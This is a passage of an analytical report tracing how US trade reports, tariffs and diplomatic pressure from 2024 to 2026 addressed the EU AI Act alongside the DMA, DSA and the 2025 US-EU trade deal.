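USTR published the 2025 edition on 31 March 2025. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2025), in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, that edition has a few pages on the EU's digital rules, covering the DSA, the DMA, the Data Act and the AI Act before the GDPR. In the 2024 edition, the AI Act appeared only under intellectual property.

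In *Trump's USTR Puts America First* (2025), NetChoice compared the two editions and described the AI Act as a "new compliance burden" in the later one. USTR had already criticised the Act in 2023 and 2024. But if NetChoice described the entry fairly, USTR was again objecting to what the Act requires of companies in general, not just to the risk of leaks. Neither NetChoice nor Zweifel-Keegan mentioned source code, but both accounts are short, so USTR may have kept that complaint as well.

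USTR also broadened its definition of a trade barrier in the 2025 edition, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Approaching 'Reciprocal Tariffs' Implementation* (2025). The 2024 edition had defined barriers narrowly and recognised each country's sovereignty. Under the broader definition, USTR could list the AI Act again without a new argument against it. CCIA (2025) welcomed the return of several barriers to the report. Public Citizen's *2025 Annual USTR Report Resurrects Corporate Wishlist* (2025) accused the Trump administration of reversing "modest but meaningful progress" and included AI laws among the report's targets.

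USTR (2026) submitted the next edition to the President and Congress on 31 March 2026. In *Trump's Updated "Special Book"*, St. Louis (2026), who directs Public Citizen's trade campaign, found that the report still listed the AI Act as a barrier, much as in the previous year. St. Louis found more change in its treatment of other countries. USTR now also criticised AI policies in five other jurisdictions, mostly because they supported local AI industries. For example, it objected to Japan's subsidies for domestic AI infrastructure and to public purchasing rules in Korea and Ecuador. These are more conventional trade complaints than the one about the AI Act, which imposes the same duties on European and American companies.

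In comments for the 2026 edition, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) told USTR that the AI Act and several other EU measures each cost major American technology firms over $100 million a year in direct compliance, or probably would. ICLE asked USTR to treat the Act as a significant barrier but opposed retaliatory tariffs. It applied the same minimum to measures as different as the DMA and a draft law on space activities, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of the AI Act in particular. In the same round, Public Citizen argued in its *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report* (2025) that the Act did not belong in the report.

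In *Map* (2026), Public Citizen compared industry's comments with the finished 2026 edition. It counted 76 countries whose digital policies USTR had targeted, up from 65 in 2025, and claimed "a direct throughline from industry demands to Trump's trade agenda". Industry got much of what it wanted, but the overlap doesn't show that a particular filing caused a particular entry, because USTR also collects complaints from embassies and other agencies. USTR had also criticised the AI Act's protection of source code without any known request from industry.

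The two sentences from 2024 would have fitted better in the Special 301 report, which is about intellectual property. USTR released the 2026 edition of that report on 30 April 2026 and added the EU to its watch list (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Special 301 Report*, 2026). The listing alone is not evidence that the AI Act played a part, because USTR had several other complaints about intellectual property in the EU, including a long-running one about the protection of regional product names.

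### Tariffs, fines and the trade deal

US officials talked mostly about laws other than the AI Act in their wider campaign against EU digital rules. In February 2025 Trump ordered action against foreign taxes, fines and regulations that burden American technology companies. The White House named the DMA and the DSA as EU laws that would face scrutiny in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Issues Directive to Prevent the Unfair Exploitation* (2025). It also recalled the Section 301 cases that Trump's first administration opened against digital services taxes.

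The same month, Trump told USTR and the Department of Commerce to investigate unfair foreign practices and work out a "reciprocal" tariff for each country. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg expected the inquiry to cover many of the concerns in the NTE report (*USTR Enumerates Foreign Trade Barriers Ahead of Tariff Announcement*, 2025). When Trump announced the tariffs on 2 April, he waved the new edition and called it his "special book", according to Public Citizen's *Method to the Madness* (2025).

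The report's comments on the AI Act probably did not affect the tariffs. Two days before the tariffs were announced, Reuters reporter Lawder wrote in *USTR releases trade barriers report ahead of Trump's reciprocal tariffs* that it was unclear how the 397-page document would influence them. Of its complaints about the EU, Lawder highlighted those about digital services taxes and the carbon border levy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Tariffs and Trade Framework Agreement*, Trump justified the tariffs by citing trade deficits. If the deficits also determined the rates, the EU's rate would have been the same without an entry on the AI Act. A separate USTR report was supposed to have informed the rates, but the agency had not published it by October 2025, according to Public Citizen.

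Later that April the Commission fined Apple and Meta under the DMA. Axios' *Trump's trade war collides with EU's moves on Big Tech* (2025) reported that a USTR official complained the EU had "again raced ahead to set digital policy for the U.S." USTR also posted a list of ten "unfair digital trade practices" that highlighted digital services taxes.

The US government criticized the AI Act directly in 2025, but outside the trade talks. It sent the EU a letter objecting to the Act as a whole and to the code of practice for general-purpose models, which it called excessively burdensome, according to Deccan Herald's *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*. The code is voluntary and explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios called it "unfortunate" that American companies had to sign the code to access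 the European market, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'*. CCIA had made similar objections in its comments for the 2024 edition, but USTR had not adopted them.

The EU refused to negotiate over any of the laws. Before the two sides reached a deal that summer, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act were "not part of trade negotiations from our side", according to the Washington Examiner's *EU tech rules off limits in Trump trade deal*.

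Trump and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced the deal in Scotland on 27 July 2025, but the joint statement did not come out until 21 August. Its wording on digital rules was one obstacle. The United States wanted to leave room for concessions on the DSA, according to Bloomberg's *EU-US Trade Statement Held Up Over Digital Laws, FT Says* (2025).

In the final text, the two sides promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers" but named no EU digital law, PYMNTS reported. The Commission then said that changes to the DMA and the DSA had never been up for negotiation. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act* traces the promise to friction over those two laws.

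The EU also confirmed in the statement that it would not adopt network usage fees. USTR had complained about both these fees and source code in the 2024 report, but the statement mentions only the fees by name. The promise was easy for the EU to make because the Commission had already given up on the fees.

The vague promise on digital barriers settled little. In October 2025 the Trump administration sent a new proposal that sought talks on EU legislation, including digital and technology rules. Brussels repeated that its autonomy was a red line, according to Bloomberg's *EU Worries New US Asks Risk Undermining Trade Deal* (2025). The proposal was broad enough to cover the AI Act, but CCIA put the DMA first among its requests under the digital pledge in *State of Play on Key Digital Trade Barriers* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also hinted that lower steel and aluminium tariffs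 would depend on looser digital rules, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*. That paper identified the DMA and the DSA as the main US concerns.

In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the DSA. Days later Greer said the trade deal included language on "no discrimination against US digital actors" and expressed concern about how the EU was implementing it, according to Bloomberg's *Greer 'Disappointed' in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). USTR also accused the EU of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives" against American service providers. The EU replied that its rules apply "equally and fairly" to all companies, according to Briefly's *Bursting AI bubble may be EU's "secret weapon" in clash with Trump*.

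At the end of the month the United States barred five Europeans from entry. The best known was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had announced the agreement on the AI Act in 2023. Bloomberg's *US, EU Feuds on Digital Rules Set to Erupt in 2026* (2025) describes Breton as an architect of the DSA and links the bans to a dispute over free speech. CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine* connects them to work on the DMA and the DSA. It also finds that the administration has tried to put clauses against digital regulation into trade agreements with other countries, such as Malaysia and Indonesia.

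### The push for a Section 301 case

On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers, removing the administration's main means of imposing tariffs. The administration responded with a temporary global tariff of 10% and new Section 301 investigations, according to the accounting firm BDO (2026). One of the investigations covered the EU, but it concerned excess manufacturing capacity (Shea, 2026, *EU trade deal may face new hurdle*).

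Supporters of a Section 301 case on EU digital rules focused on laws other than the AI Act. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called for investigations into the DMA, the DSA and discriminatory enforcement of the GDPR in *Defending American Tech in Global Markets* (2025). Six months later, in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), it argued only against the DMA. By then Greer had confirmed that the US government was discussing the DMA with the Commission, "really for the first time ever". ITIF proposed an investigation in case those talks failed.

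USTR kept pressing after the EU made progress on its side of the trade deal. In May 2026 the EU provisionally agreed to legislation removing import duties on American goods. USTR welcomed the agreement but said Brussels also had to deal with non-tariff barriers, according to Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026). By June Trump was threatening 100% tariffs on countries with digital services taxes, as Public Citizen noted when it published its map.

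US officials reacted most strongly when American companies had to pay taxes or fines. No American company had to pay either under the AI Act in 2025. That could change, because American companies make many of the general-purpose models the Act covers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on these models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

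### Why the EU delayed part of the Act

The EU loosened the AI Act while the United States was pressing it over digital rules. In July 2025 a Commission spokesperson ruled out any delay, saying "There is no pause", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI regulation update* (2025). Four months later the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. The amending law of July 2026 delayed their start until December 2027 at the earliest.

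Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) attributes the proposal to concerns in Europe, where companies and policymakers worried about how the rules would work in practice and affect the EU's competitiveness. Many companies welcomed the extra time to resolve technical uncertainties, but others worried about how the delay would affect the AI standards they were waiting for.

In an open letter of April 2026, the American campaign groups EPIC (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and Public Citizen joined others in warning that even established laws were not safe from "Big Tech influence and diplomatic bullying". They said that, "regardless of intent", the EU would embolden the US administration by simplifying its rules at such a moment.

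RANE's *The Fate of the EU's Ambitious AI Act* (2025) described calls for delay from within the EU and from the United States. But the EU's choice of what to postpone fits the domestic explanation better. The US government had complained most specifically about the code for general-purpose models, yet the duties behind that code took effect on 2 August 2025, as planned, according to the timetable in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Austria*. The EU delayed the high-risk requirements instead. It may have hoped that this would please Washington too, but nobody has produced evidence of a bargain.

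The delay also puts off the situation that worried USTR in 2024, without necessarily giving companies' source code any better protection.

### Traces of the 2024 text

No known later document cites the 2024 report's two sentences on the AI Act. Later US government documents cite the report on other matters. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade Relations* uses it as a source on high EU tariffs on goods such as fish and trucks. The International Trade Administration's *EU Country Commercial Guide* refers exporters to it in a passage on barriers to the EU market, including the digital economy. That referral is odd, since USTR had removed most of its criticism of EU digital laws from the 2024 edition.

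The US government raised source code directly with the EU before the 2024 report. CEPA's *US and Europe Look Set to Clash Over Artificial Intelligence* describes US objections to the draft Act. Some European policymakers wanted authorities to have full access to a high-risk system's code when "necessary", and Washington asked the EU to define that word. This makes it more likely that the complaint in the NTE report began inside the government and not with a trade association. However, Washington was asking when an authority could see the code, not how well the authority would protect it.

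Industry also kept complaining about source code. In *Method to the Madness*, Public Citizen lists access to source code among the things that technology companies want to limit through trade policy. In a filing, ACT objects to governments that make companies place their code in escrow, where a third party holds it, as a condition of selling in their markets. Both complaints are about having to disclose code at all. ACT had made much the same objection before USTR published its complaint about the AI Act, so the later objection need not have come from the 2024 report.

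There is better evidence that the report's omissions fed later US pressure. After the 2024 edition came out, CCIA accused USTR of choosing "to minimize many previously cited barriers" and named the AI Act among the laws that earlier editions had identified. The Chamber then asked Greer to correct the error, and USTR restored much of what it had cut. NetChoice praised the 2025 edition by contrasting it with the previous one.

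The timing of the Chamber's request, shortly before the 2025 edition, does not prove that it changed the text. The body of the Chamber's letter to Greer does not mention the AI Act, though the annexes might, and USTR staff had probably drafted much of the report by the time the Chamber wrote. Greer would very likely have dropped the Biden administration's approach anyway, since Trump's first administration had fought digital services taxes and the White House was already preparing in February 2025 to act against EU digital rules.

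The cuts are also a weak explanation for the AI Act's return. USTR repeats many entries from one year to the next, as it did with the complaint about source code, so if it had kept the broader entry in 2024, it would probably have included it in the 2025 edition too. But the omission gave industry a grievance and let Greer's supporters present an old complaint as a new defence of American companies.
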